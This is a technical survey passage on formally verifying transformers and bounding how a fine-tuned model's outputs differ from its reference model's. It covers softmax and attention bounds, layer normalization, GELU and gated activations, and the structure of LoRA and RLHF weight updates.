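*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) bounds softmax as one function. It keeps curved bounds through all the steps and replaces them with a plane only once, at the end. Its ER bound uses the exponentials and reciprocal above. Its LSE bound instead bounds the logarithm of the weight and exponentiates the result. A variant, called LSE-star here, measures every score relative to that of the token likely to score highest, which helps when one token has most of the weight.

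Suppose there are two tokens, and the second token's score minus the first's can be anywhere in [−2, 2]. When the scores are equal, the first token's true attention weight is 0.5. The bounds on its weight at that point, calculated by hand from the formulas, are [0.21, 0.91] for the step-by-step method, [0.21, 0.79] for ER and [0.32, 0.67] for LSE.

Wei and colleagues tested the bounds inside a CROWN-style verifier on three MNIST classifiers with attention and on a transformer that classifies movie reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The table gives the percentage of test inputs for which each bound proved the prediction stays correct. The input change is per pixel for MNIST and per entry of the word vectors for SST-2.

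| Model | Input change | Step by step | ER | LSE | LSE-star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| MNIST, small | 5/256 | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| MNIST, small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| MNIST, medium | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| MNIST, medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| MNIST, medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
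| MNIST, large | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| MNIST, large | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| MNIST, large | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| SST-2 | 0.06 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 57.4 |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| SST-2 | 0.16 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.2 |

On MNIST the new bounds often at least double the number of proofs, but on SST-2 they never add more than 2.2 percentage points. Wei and colleagues don't explain the contrast. Perhaps other operations caused most of the looseness in the SST-2 model.

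The auto_LiRPA library now includes these bounds. Ataei used the library for the CROWN results on GPT-2 heads, so those large errors remain even with the improved softmax bounds.

### The best bound from score intervals

A verifier usually needs the largest or smallest value of a weighted average Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ rather than the individual weights aⱼ. Here cⱼ is a fixed number for each token, such as one coordinate of its value vector. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an exact solution for the case where each score can vary independently within its own interval.

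Raising one token's score always moves the average toward that token's cⱼ. The average can therefore be maximized by setting the scores of tokens with large cⱼ to the upper ends of their intervals and the other scores to the lower ends. With n tokens sorted by cⱼ, the algorithm only has to try n + 1 places to switch between the two ends, instead of 2ⁿ combinations.

For example, let three tokens have cⱼ = 0, 1 and 2, and let each score lie in [−1, 1]. The weighted average of the cⱼ reaches its maximum of 1.68 when the last token's score is 1 and the other two are −1. Bounding each weight separately gives an upper bound of 0.79 on each weight and therefore 2.36 on the average, which is more than the largest cⱼ.

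Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this method into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small models that tell handwritten zeros from ones. With 16 image patches as tokens and a pixel radius of 0.03, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. With 49 patches, the share rose from 46.5 to 92.5 percent. With all ten digits, the gain at the same radius was much smaller in absolute terms, from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

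They also compared the method with Wei and colleagues' LSE bound on synthetic attention problems. The exact method gave tighter bounds at every length from 4 to 128 tokens, and at 128 tokens it took 0.08 seconds, compared with 2.0 for the LSE bound. But neither method proved any cases with 32 or more tokens.

A tighter bound requires information that the score intervals leave out, such as how the scores vary together or how a token's score varies with its value. For example, if a token's value falls as its score rises, the interval bound still combines the highest value with the most attention, even though no input produces both.

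*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps some of this information. It computes softmax from the differences between scores and writes all the weights as polynomials in the same variables, so subtracting one weight from another accounts for the tendency of one to fall when the other rises. A differential verifier based on zonotopes would need the same property for a token's weights in the reference and updated models.

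### How a change in scores changes the pattern

Even exact bounds on each model's attention weights give a poor bound on their difference. In the two-token example, the original model's attention weight lies in [0.12, 0.88]. If fine-tuning changes the score difference by at most 0.1, the fine-tuned model's weight lies in [0.11, 0.89]. Subtracting the ranges gives about [−0.77, 0.77], but the weight actually changes by at most 0.025.

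The following rule is a derivation, not a published verifier's method. Let a₁ⱼ and a₂ⱼ be token j's weights in the reference and updated models, and let δⱼ be the updated score minus the reference score. Since exp(s + δ) = exp(s)·exp(δ), the reference scores enter only through the reference weights:

**a₂ⱼ = a₁ⱼ · exp(δⱼ) / Σₗ a₁ₗ exp(δₗ).**

The denominator is a weighted average of the factors exp(δₗ), so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. Let range δ be the largest δⱼ minus the smallest. Fine-tuning then multiplies each attention weight by a factor between exp(−range δ) and exp(range δ).

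Adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax. If fine-tuning changes only the bias vector that a head adds to its keys, every token's score for a given query shifts by the same amount, so the pattern stays the same however large the change is.

A verifier should therefore bound the differences δⱼ − δₗ directly rather than bounding each δⱼ and subtracting. In the first block that fine-tuning changes, δⱼ − δₗ equals zᵢᵀ(M₂ − M₁)(zⱼ − zₗ), so any component that zⱼ and zₗ share also cancels.

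The factor is most useful for small weights. For the pattern as a whole, Ataei proves that

**Σⱼ |a₂ⱼ − a₁ⱼ| ≤ ½ · range δ,**

for any number of tokens. The proof moves the scores gradually from their old values to their new ones. At each moment, the rate at which the pattern changes is the average distance of the δⱼ from their mean, weighted by the current attention weights. That average is largest when half the weight is on tokens with the largest δⱼ and half on tokens with the smallest, and it then equals half the range.

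Nair (2025) proves a similar result in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*. In every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean and maximum norms, the pattern changes by at most half as much as the scores. Many earlier analyses assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm. Ataei's version suits a difference bound better because adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect it. If every score rises by 5, Nair's bound in the maximum norm allows a weight to change by up to 2.5, while Ataei's bound is 0.

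Suppose the range δ is 0.1. Each weight changes by a factor between about 0.905 and 1.105, and the absolute changes add up to at most 0.05. Since the increases and decreases balance, no single weight can change by more than 0.025. For a weight of 0.01, the factor gives a tighter bound of about 0.001. If the values that the head averages lie within an interval of length 1, the change in the pattern moves the head's output by at most 0.025.

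### Why the score changes matter more than softmax

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi blame softmax attention for the difficulty of verifying transformers, while Ataei writes that "softmax by itself is not a source of difficulty". Their results are compatible. Older approximations of softmax lost a lot of precision, but once the score intervals are known, sorting gives the exact answer. The NP-hardness of a single head comes from the query-key product that produces the scores.

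The total change in the attention pattern is at most half the range of δ, whatever the reference pattern, so the verifier can use this limit without tight bounds on the reference weights. It does need tight bounds on δ, which depends on the queries and keys.

In the earlier GPT-2 example, with key entries in [−2, 2], a score could change by at most 0.16 in either direction, so range δ is at most 0.32 and the pattern changes by at most 0.16 in total. If the verifier could only prove that the key entries lie in [−20, 20], the same update would give bounds of 3.2 on range δ and 1.6 on the total change. Two patterns can never differ by more than 2 in total, so the bound provides no information once range δ reaches 4.

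### When one token dominates

The bound can be much tighter if one token receives almost all the attention. Suppose that, throughout the input region, one token's score in the reference model exceeds every other score by at least γ. Ataei shows that the other n − 1 tokens together then receive at most

η = (n − 1)e^(−γ) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ)).

Combining this with the factor above, we can again derive a bound, this time on the difference. If the dominant token loses weight, only the other tokens can gain, and their gains total at most η(exp(range δ) − 1). If it gains weight, only the others can lose, and their losses have the same limit. Total gains equal total losses, so the total absolute change is at most 2η(exp(range δ) − 1).

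With 20 tokens, γ = 10 and range δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.00018, compared with 0.05 from the general bound. But the margin γ has to grow with the context length. With 20 tokens and γ = 3, the other 19 could still receive almost half the attention weight. With 1,000 tokens, γ has to be about 7 to guarantee that the dominant token receives half.

A weaker property, that both models attend most to the same token, can be checked without bounding softmax, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Fine-tuning changes the gap between any two scores by at most range δ, so the top token stays the same if γ is larger than range δ.

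*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut for a single model under input changes. It bounds the difference between two scores as a polynomial in the input and checks its sign. On a small transformer, this method proved the top token stable in about 28 percentage points more cases, on average, than CROWN did.

They also applied it to two heads in GPT-2 small's first block, both of which earlier research had described as attending to a previous occurrence of a repeated word. The test used 60 sentences with a repeated name and let every entry of the token vectors vary by 0.0005. One head provably kept its top token in all 60 sentences, and the other in only one. A failed proof doesn't show that the top token changes, but it means a verifier can't assume that head has a dominant token.

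### When several tokens compete

The general bound is nearly exact when two tokens share the attention equally. With range δ = 0.1, one token's attention can rise from 0.5 to about 0.525 while the other's falls by the same amount, for a total change of just under 0.05. A better softmax rule would barely tighten the bound in this case. If the bound is too loose, the verifier has to find a smaller δ.

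For single heads, Ataei finds that all tested methods are loose when several tokens compete and the scores can vary widely. In synthetic heads, this happens when the certified range of the most uncertain attention weight spans a factor between e and e⁸ (about 3,000). In GPT-2 small, 94 percent of cases (each one head at one position in one prompt) fall in this band when each normalized token can move by 1 percent of its length. Across all radii tested, only 2 of 6,480 cases had a provably dominant token.

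Ataei's own certificate also loses accuracy in these cases. Its error was at most 10 percent of the output's range of movement in every case at a radius of 0.2 percent, but in only 37 percent of cases at a radius of 1 percent.

Splitting the score intervals and bounding each part separately tightens the certificate. On one prompt at the 1 percent radius, the median gap between the certificate and the best value found by search fell from 8.7 to 2.0 percent of the output's range after 24 optimization runs per head. A differential verifier could also split on scores, but this would tighten the bound on the pattern change only if the parts also had narrower ranges for δ.

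## Layer normalization, activation functions and the cost of bounding operations separately

The attention bounds so far require the verifier to already have ranges for the normalized tokens. GPT-2 small produces these tokens by layer normalization, which it applies 25 times, once before each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs and once before the final matrix. A differential verifier therefore needs a rule for normalization and another for the activation function inside each MLP.

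### A difference bound for normalization

Layer normalization divides every centered coordinate by the token vector's standard deviation, which depends on all the coordinates, so changing one input coordinate changes every output coordinate. Division also enlarges differences when the divisor is small. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, points out that normalization is not Lipschitz as the standard deviation approaches zero, so no fixed factor limits how much it can enlarge a difference. Implementations add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root (10⁻⁵ in GPT-2), which makes the factor finite but still very large.

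The following bound is a derivation, not a published verifier's rule. Let x be a token vector in the reference model and y the matching vector in the updated model, each with D entries. Let P be the operation that subtracts the mean, and let

s_x = √(‖Px‖²/D + 10⁻⁵)

be the standard deviation of x including the constant. Leaving out the learned gain and bias, the normalized vector is N(x) = Px/s_x. Subtracting and adding Py/s_x gives the exact equation

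N(y) − N(x) = P(y − x)/s_x + N(y)·(s_x − s_y)/s_x.

The first term is the incoming difference, rescaled. The second term corrects for the change in the standard deviation, and two facts limit its size:

- The length of N(y) is at most √D, because s_y is at least ‖Py‖/√D.
- s_x and s_y differ by at most ‖P(x − y)‖/√D. To see this, append the entry √(D·10⁻⁵) to both Px and Py. The lengths of the extended vectors are √D·s_x and √D·s_y, and two lengths can't differ by more than the distance between the vectors.

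Each term is therefore at most ‖P(x − y)‖/s_x, and so

**‖N(y) − N(x)‖ ≤ 2‖P(x − y)‖/s_x.**

If s_x is 1, an incoming difference of length 0.01 grows to at most 0.02. If the verifier can guarantee only the constant, s_x could be as small as √10⁻⁵, or about 0.0032, and the same difference could grow by a factor of about 632, to 6.3.

The Dunkl–Williams inequality for normalized vectors replaces 2/s_x with 2/(s_x + s_y), which halves the worst factor to 316. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) gives the derivative of layer normalization, which leads to the same factor of 1/s for very small changes. Some published constants are much looser. The formula in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) has an extra factor of D, so it gives about 243,000 for GPT-2 small before multiplying by the gain.

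The learned gain g multiplies each coordinate, so it can enlarge the bound by at most a factor of its largest absolute entry. If fine-tuning also changes the gain and bias, the output difference gets two more terms, (g₂ − g₁) ⊙ N(x) and b₂ − b₁, as in the affine step.

Normalization also limits how far apart its outputs can be. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) proves that no normalized coordinate exceeds √D, even without the constant added to the variance. The normalized vector also has length at most √D, so two such vectors are at most 2√D apart, or about 55 in GPT-2 small. That bound is too loose to be useful for the layers that follow.

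Many newer language models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without first subtracting the mean. The same derivation works with P removed and s_x = √(‖x‖²/D + constant), so the bound becomes 2‖x − y‖/s_x.

### Finding a lower bound on the standard deviation

A factor of several hundred is possible only for a token vector whose coordinates are nearly all equal. The practical difficulty is proving that no input in the region produces such a vector.

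Shi and colleagues break normalization into squares, a square root, a reciprocal and a product, and enclose each between two lines. Their lower line for a square is 0 whenever the range of the centered coordinate includes 0. With a larger input region, this happens for many coordinates, so the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small and the upper bound on the output very large.

For example, let half of 768 coordinates be 1 and the other half −1, so the standard deviation is 1, and let the vector move anywhere within a Euclidean distance of 2. Any single coordinate can reach 0, so bounding the squares one at a time leaves only the constant 10⁻⁵. But the coordinates cannot all move that far at once. By the argument about lengths above, the standard deviation falls by at most 2/√768, so it stays above 0.92. The factor in the difference bound is then about 2.2 instead of 632.

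This improvement depends on the shape of the region. If every coordinate could move by 1 independently, the region would contain the zero vector, and the standard deviation could be zero. A verifier that passes only separate coordinate ranges from layer to layer often faces this problem, even when the original input region was a ball. To avoid it, the verifier must also keep a bound on the length of the whole vector.

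Shi and colleagues avoided the division by training models whose normalization only subtracts the mean and applies the learned gain and bias. They compared these models with standard ones. The table gives the average Euclidean-norm radius they could prove, as a share of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction.

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Proved share, standard | Accuracy, no division | Proved share, no division |
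|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% | 0.13% | 91.5% | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% | 0.016% | 91.5% | 14% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% | 0.082% | 83.2% | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% | 0.017% | 83.5% | 50% |

The shares somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because the nearest such word was 14 to 25 times farther away in the standard models. The proved radii themselves grew roughly 25 to 100 times larger, with almost no change in accuracy. All the radii from Shi and colleagues quoted in the discussion of attention come from models without the division, so they overstate what the method can prove about an ordinary transformer.

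Work on image models led to a similar conclusion. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which proves robustness by limiting how much each layer can enlarge a difference between inputs, calls layer normalization "nonviable" for this purpose. *LipsFormer* (2023) replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, which centers the vector without dividing by its standard deviation. Both approaches require choosing the architecture before training, so they can't be applied to a language model that has already been trained.

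### Removing normalization from a trained model

Developers can also remove the division after training. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) did this for GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The method replaces the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which turns normalization into an affine map. Replacing every normalization at once ruins the model, so the method replaces them one at a time and trains the model to recover after each replacement. An extra training penalty keeps the standard deviations of different tokens similar.

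In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), Somani applied this procedure to a model the size of GPT-2 small, aiming to make parts of it checkable by a solver. The model used sparsemax instead of softmax, and the piecewise-linear LeakyReLU instead of GELU. Training took 5,000 steps and 1.311 billion tokens, and the procedure had replaced all 25 normalizations by step 3,400. Somani then folded each fixed map into the weights of the next layer, which changed no logit by more than 0.00007.

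The table gives the average prediction loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 architecture, trained by Somani | 3.1340 |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 |
| The same model after removing normalization | 3.2056 |

Removal itself raised the loss by 0.0087, or slightly under 1 percent in perplexity. The total increase over the ordinary architecture was 0.0716, most of it from sparsemax. Training from scratch with BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalization, raised the loss more, by 0.184. On a second dataset, WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 57.2 to 52.5 after removal, though Somani notes that this is a single run and that the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

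Removing normalization seems to hurt performance somewhat more in a softmax model. Baroni and colleagues compared each model with a copy that had the same amount of further training but kept its normalization. On OpenWebText, removal raised the loss by 0.067 for GPT-2 small and 0.025 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) uses a different schedule, which phases the normalizations out together, and reports losses in the same range for a version that keeps the final one.

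Average loss can hide failures that matter for verification. On The Pile, a broader collection of text, the average loss was 2.4 for the original GPT-2 XL and 130 for the version without normalization, but the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Baroni and colleagues trace the high average to very few sequences on which the model is far too confident. A fixed divisor doesn't limit the size of the normalized vector, so an unusual input can produce extreme values. A proof has to hold for every input in its region, including any like this.

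Without the division, the affine rule carries differences through exactly, so removing normalization would solve the normalization problem for a differential verifier. But the proof would apply only to the modified models. If developers removed normalization separately from a reference model and its fine-tune, the two removal runs would change the weights differently and add to the difference being bounded. Developers would do better to remove normalization from the reference model once, then fine-tune and deploy that version. Removal also leaves the attention products, which Somani identifies as the remaining bottleneck at this scale.

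### GELU

GELU(x) multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Unlike ReLU, it is not monotonic, because it falls slightly below zero for negative inputs before rising. Its slope ranges from about −0.129 to 1.129. *CertViT* (2023) gives the largest slope as 1.12, which is slightly too low for a sound verifier, which should round the maximum up to 1.13.

If a neuron's input changes by d, the output of a ReLU changes by between 0 and d. With GELU, the output can change by up to 1.13d, or by up to 0.13d in the opposite direction. DiffRNN's rule for the sigmoid (Mohammadinejad et al.) doesn't work here because it relies on the output difference always growing with d, and with GELU the difference can also shrink.

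A bound on the activation function's slope still gives a usable rule, as in Kern and colleagues' extension of VeryDiff. Suppose a neuron's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5] in both models and differs by at most 0.1. GELU's slope on that range lies between 0.13 and 0.87, so the outputs differ by at most 0.087. Subtracting the two output ranges would give a difference range of [−0.5, 0.5]. A zonotope-based verifier can also preserve the output difference's dependence on the input difference d by writing the output difference as 0.5d ± 0.037, where 0.5 is the midpoint of the slope range.

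If the slope range is too wide, the verifier can split the neuron's input range. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does this for single networks. Smooth functions have no obvious split point like ReLU's 0, so the method optimizes the split points in advance.

### Gated activations

Many newer language models use a gated MLP such as SwiGLU, which applies two linear maps to the token to get g and u, then computes SiLU(g)·u, where SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g. Both factors depend on the input, so the gate adds another product to every MLP neuron. With a = SiLU(g), the product rule from attention gives the difference between the two networks' products as (a₂ − a₁)·u₂ + a₁·(u₂ − u₁).

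SiLU's slope never exceeds 1.1. If g and u both lie in [−3, 3] and each changes by at most 0.01, the first term is at most 1.1 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.033. The second is at most 2.86 × 0.01 = 0.0286, because SiLU(3) is about 2.86. Their sum is at most about 0.062, compared with 0.0113 for a GELU neuron whose input changes by 0.01.

The gap widens as the ranges grow. GELU's largest slope limits how much a given change in input can change its output, whatever the input's value, but a gated neuron multiplies each change by the size of the other factor. If the verifier could only prove that g and u lie in [−30, 30], the gated neuron's bound would be about 0.63, while GELU's would stay the same. The LSTMs that DiffRNN verified are easier in this respect because their gates never exceed 1, whereas SiLU(g) has no upper limit.

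### Residual additions

If the residual stream holds x₁ and x₂ in the two models and a layer adds h₁ and h₂ to it, the new difference is

(x₂ + h₂) − (x₁ + h₁) = (x₂ − x₁) + (h₂ − h₁).

This step is exact. It carries the existing difference forward unchanged and adds the difference the layer produced. The two differences can cancel if the verifier expresses them in the same variables.

GPT-2 normalizes only the copy of the residual stream that each layer reads. Suppose a layer's weights are the same in both models and the layer enlarges differences in its normalized input by a factor of at most c. By the sharper bound, the difference in the stream grows by a factor of at most 1 + c/s, where s is a lower bound on the standard deviation in both models. With c = 1, this factor is 1.1 if s is 10, and about 317 if the only available lower bound comes from the constant added to the variance. BERT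 normalizes the whole stream after every addition, so the division affects the entire difference.

### A sum of separate maxima

Most verifiers bound one operation at a time. Ataei proves that this can make the overall bound looser than necessary, even when each individual bound is as tight as possible. The verifier adds up the largest value each operation can reach separately, but the operations may not be able to reach those values on the same input.

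For a point within distance 1 of the origin, x₁² + x₂² is at most 1. Bounding the two squares separately gives 2, because each can reach 1, though not both at once. The variance in layer normalization is a similar case, an average of D squares, one for each centered coordinate of the token vector. If the vector can move by a distance ρ in any direction, the squared changes of these coordinates contribute at most ρ²/D to the variance. Bounding the coordinates separately gives (D − 1)ρ²/D, which is larger by a factor of D − 1, or 767 in GPT-2 small.

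The result is about the *second-order remainder*, the part of a function's change left after subtracting the best linear approximation at the center of the region. For small regions, the remainder shrinks with the square of the radius. Linear bounds can follow the linear part closely, so the loss of tightness comes from the remainder.

Better slopes can't prevent this loss. As with the planes around a product, a straight line above a curve must be at least as high at the midpoint as the average of the curve's two end values. At the center of the region, every operation's input is at the midpoint of its range and every true remainder is 0, so the gaps between the lines and the curves add up at that one input.

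Ataei gives a formula for the excess when the region is a ball and every operation is a function of one variable that curves upward at a constant rate. If Q is the matrix of second derivatives, the true maximum of the remainder is

½ρ² · (largest eigenvalue of Q),

whereas any method that bounds operations separately gives at least

½ρ² · (sum of all eigenvalues of Q).

The ratio of the two is the *effective rank* of Q. It is close to 1 if nearly all the curvature lies in one direction and large if the curvature is spread across many directions.

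### Measurements on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested this prediction by moving a single token's vector within a small ball at the input of one GPT-2 block. The function tested was the block's effect on one attention head in the next block, measured along the direction to which that head's output is most sensitive. The test covered four pairs of neighboring blocks, the 12 heads of each second block, and radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the vector's length, for 132 cases.

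According to the theory, bounding the operations separately should overestimate the remainder by a median factor of 140, with individual cases between 33 and 722. CROWN's bounds were looser still. At the two smaller radii, they were 1.26 to 2.34 times the sum of separate maxima, with a median of 1.63. The largest remainder Ataei found by search at those radii was within 1.5 percent of the exact second-order term, so the looseness comes from the bounds and not from a failure of the search.

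The effective rank, whose median was 11, explains only part of the factor of 140. The remaining factor of about 14 has two sources. Terms of opposite sign don't cancel when they are bounded separately, and the two factors of a product may not reach their maximums on the same input.

If softmax counts as one operation, GELU and the products of attention weights and values account for 79 to 92 percent of the sum of separate maxima. The variance contributes less to the looseness, despite its factor of 767, so removing normalization would leave most of it in place.

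At small radii, the linear part of the bound is much larger than the remainder, so overestimating the remainder by a factor of 140 widens the whole bound by a smaller factor. The excess matters more as the region grows. It also matters more over several blocks, because each block starts from ranges that the previous one has already widened.

### Whether the excess carries over to differences

Ataei measured one network under changes to its input. Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for the difference between a model and its fine-tune. Part of Ataei's result still applies directly, because the difference rules also need each network's own ranges, and ranges computed with CROWN include CROWN's excess.

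The case is less clear for the difference itself, because Ataei's argument applies to any sum of separately bounded operations, including the remainder of a difference. Suppose fine-tuning makes a token vector 1 percent longer, so that y = 1.01x and the variance changes by 0.0201 times its original value. This change is again a sum of 768 squares, and over a ball, bounding them separately still overestimates its second-order part by a factor of 767. Tracking the difference does help, since bounding the two models' variances separately and subtracting would give a second-order part about 51 times larger. A smaller update reduces the error proportionally, but not the ratio between the bound and the true value.

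This example and the conclusions drawn from it are derivations. In a real fine-tune, the ratio could be higher or lower. If the update affects the curvature in only a few directions, the effective rank of the difference could be lower than that of either model. But small differences can also involve more cancellation between terms, which separate bounds would not account for. Ataei's code is public, so researchers could test this by replacing the block's remainder with the difference between the remainders of a model and its fine-tune.

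The difference bound derived above for normalization avoids the factor of 767 because it limits the length of the whole vector instead of treating its coordinates separately. But it discards the direction of the difference, so the difference can't cancel against other terms in later layers. A verifier could compute both this bound and a coordinate-by-coordinate one, and use whichever is tighter at each step. Attention and GELU need their own joint bounds. Ataei's certificate provides one for a single attention head, and he suggests extending such bounds to whole blocks as one direction for further work.

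## What LoRA and RLHF updates look like to a verifier

The difference rules multiply each weight change ΔW by a range of values. The result depends on the size and direction of ΔW, which both depend on how developers fine-tuned the model. With LoRA, ΔW always has low rank. RLHF does not restrict ΔW to a particular form, but researchers have measured the updates that reinforcement learning produces.

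### LoRA in the affine rule

Let x₁ and x₂ be the vectors that enter a matrix in the reference and updated models, and let δ = x₂ − x₁. If LoRA changes the matrix from W to W + BA, the affine rule gives

(W + BA)x₂ − Wx₁ = **Wδ + B(Ax₂).**

The term Wδ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and B(Ax₂) is the difference this matrix adds. Because B has only r columns, the added difference lies in the same subspace of at most r dimensions for every token and input. This result and the ones below about later layers are derivations, not features of a published verifier.

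For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, ΔW has 16.8 million entries, but B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8 percent as many. Computing B(Ax₂) takes 1/128 as many multiplications as computing ΔW·x₂.

The low rank can also tighten bounds if the verifier treats the r numbers in Ax₂ as variables. Suppose r = 1 and A computes a = x + y from two inputs x and y in [−1, 1]. If B adds a to one output and subtracts it from another, the differences are a and −a. When a later layer sums the two outputs, a verifier that keeps a as a variable computes a difference of exactly 0, while one that stores only the range [−2, 2] for each difference gets [−4, 4].

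Interval bounds can be looser when a verifier applies A and B separately. If A has two identical rows and B subtracts A's second output from its first, BA is 0, but bounding the two outputs separately gives a nonzero range. An interval verifier should therefore compute BA first. A zonotope verifier doesn't have this problem because it applies both matrices exactly.

### How far the low dimension lasts

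Linear maps never raise the dimension of a difference. The other steps in a transformer block do, some of them immediately.

**Mixing across tokens.** Suppose a rank-16 LoRA update changes only the value matrix, in a model with 32 heads of 128 entries each. In the first changed block, both models have the same attention weights. Each head uses its weights to average the differences B(Azⱼ) over the tokens, and the result stays within the 16 dimensions that B can produce for that head. But the attention weights differ between heads, so the 32 averages no longer depend on the same 16 numbers. Together they can span 32 × 16 = 512 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

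If LoRA changes the query matrix, the change in a score is (Azᵢ) · (Bᵀkⱼ)/√128, where B is the 128 rows belonging to that head. This takes 16 products instead of 128, so a zonotope needs fewer new generators. The benefit ends at the softmax, because the new attention pattern reweights the value vectors, which can point in any direction within the head. The output difference can therefore fill all 128 dimensions.

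The difference bound for layer normalization has two terms. The first subtracts the mean from the incoming difference and rescales the result, which adds no dimensions. The second points along the updated token's own normalized vector. It adds one direction for any single input, but that direction changes with the input, so the term can add many dimensions over a whole region.

Activation functions can spread a low-dimensional difference over more dimensions. If the same difference t enters two ReLU neurons, their outputs can differ by (t, t), (t, 0), (0, t) or (0, 0), depending on which neurons are on, so the possible differences span two dimensions instead of one. A layer with thousands of neurons can spread a 16-dimensional difference over the whole residual stream. With GELU, a verifier can keep a linear part that stays in the original 16 dimensions, but it has to add a new error term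 for every neuron.

Each later adapted matrix adds its own 16 dimensions. In a model with 32 blocks, adapters on the two matrices per block that write to the residual stream could contribute 64 × 16 = 1,024 dimensions, even if every other step were linear.

### What a verifier could save

Teuber and colleagues designed VeryDiff's affine step to compute four full matrix products on zonotopes: one for each model's values, one for the difference so far, and one for the difference that the layer adds. With LoRA, the fourth takes very little compute because the weight difference is low-rank. The other three are still full products because W itself is not low-rank, so LoRA reduces the work by about a quarter. The reduction is larger at the first adapted matrix, where both models still have the same values and the difference so far is zero, so the verifier needs only one full product and the low-rank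 one.

The difference that an adapter adds to a token depends on x₂ only through the 16 numbers in Ax₂. A verifier could therefore save optimization time by tightening the bounds on those 16 numbers instead of on all 4,096 coordinates of x₂. It would still have to derive their ranges from the updated model's own bounds.

### How LoRA changes the weight matrices

A low-rank update can still have a large effect. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction (its *singular vectors*) and a strength (its *singular value*). Matrices trained with LoRA often contained *intruder dimensions*, strong pieces whose directions resembled none in the original matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, these appeared among the ten strongest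 pieces at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them there.

Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over more directions than LoRA does. Shuttleworth and colleagues estimated how many directions carried most of each update in RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 768-entry token vectors. The estimate was consistently above 400 for full fine-tuning, while for LoRA it cannot exceed its rank, r.

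Intruder dimensions also affect the model's predictions on text unrelated to the fine-tuning task. In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on math with r = 256, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength lowered math accuracy by 0.1 percent and the damage to predictions on ordinary text by 33.3 percent. Developers who want an equivalence proof on ordinary text could try the same adjustment, since it reduces the true difference on that text and probably the bound too.

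### Reinforcement learning changes few weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares published models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The models were trained with several methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and is a common alternative to the usual RLHF procedure.

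The sparsity of an update seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. Updates were sparse when the model learned from text close to what it would already write. When DPO used less familiar text, only about 7 percent of the weights stayed the same.

These counts treat two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. A sound verifier can't ignore differences that small, because millions of them can add up. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, equivalent to exact equality in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which developers usually store these models. It found that 36 to 92 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

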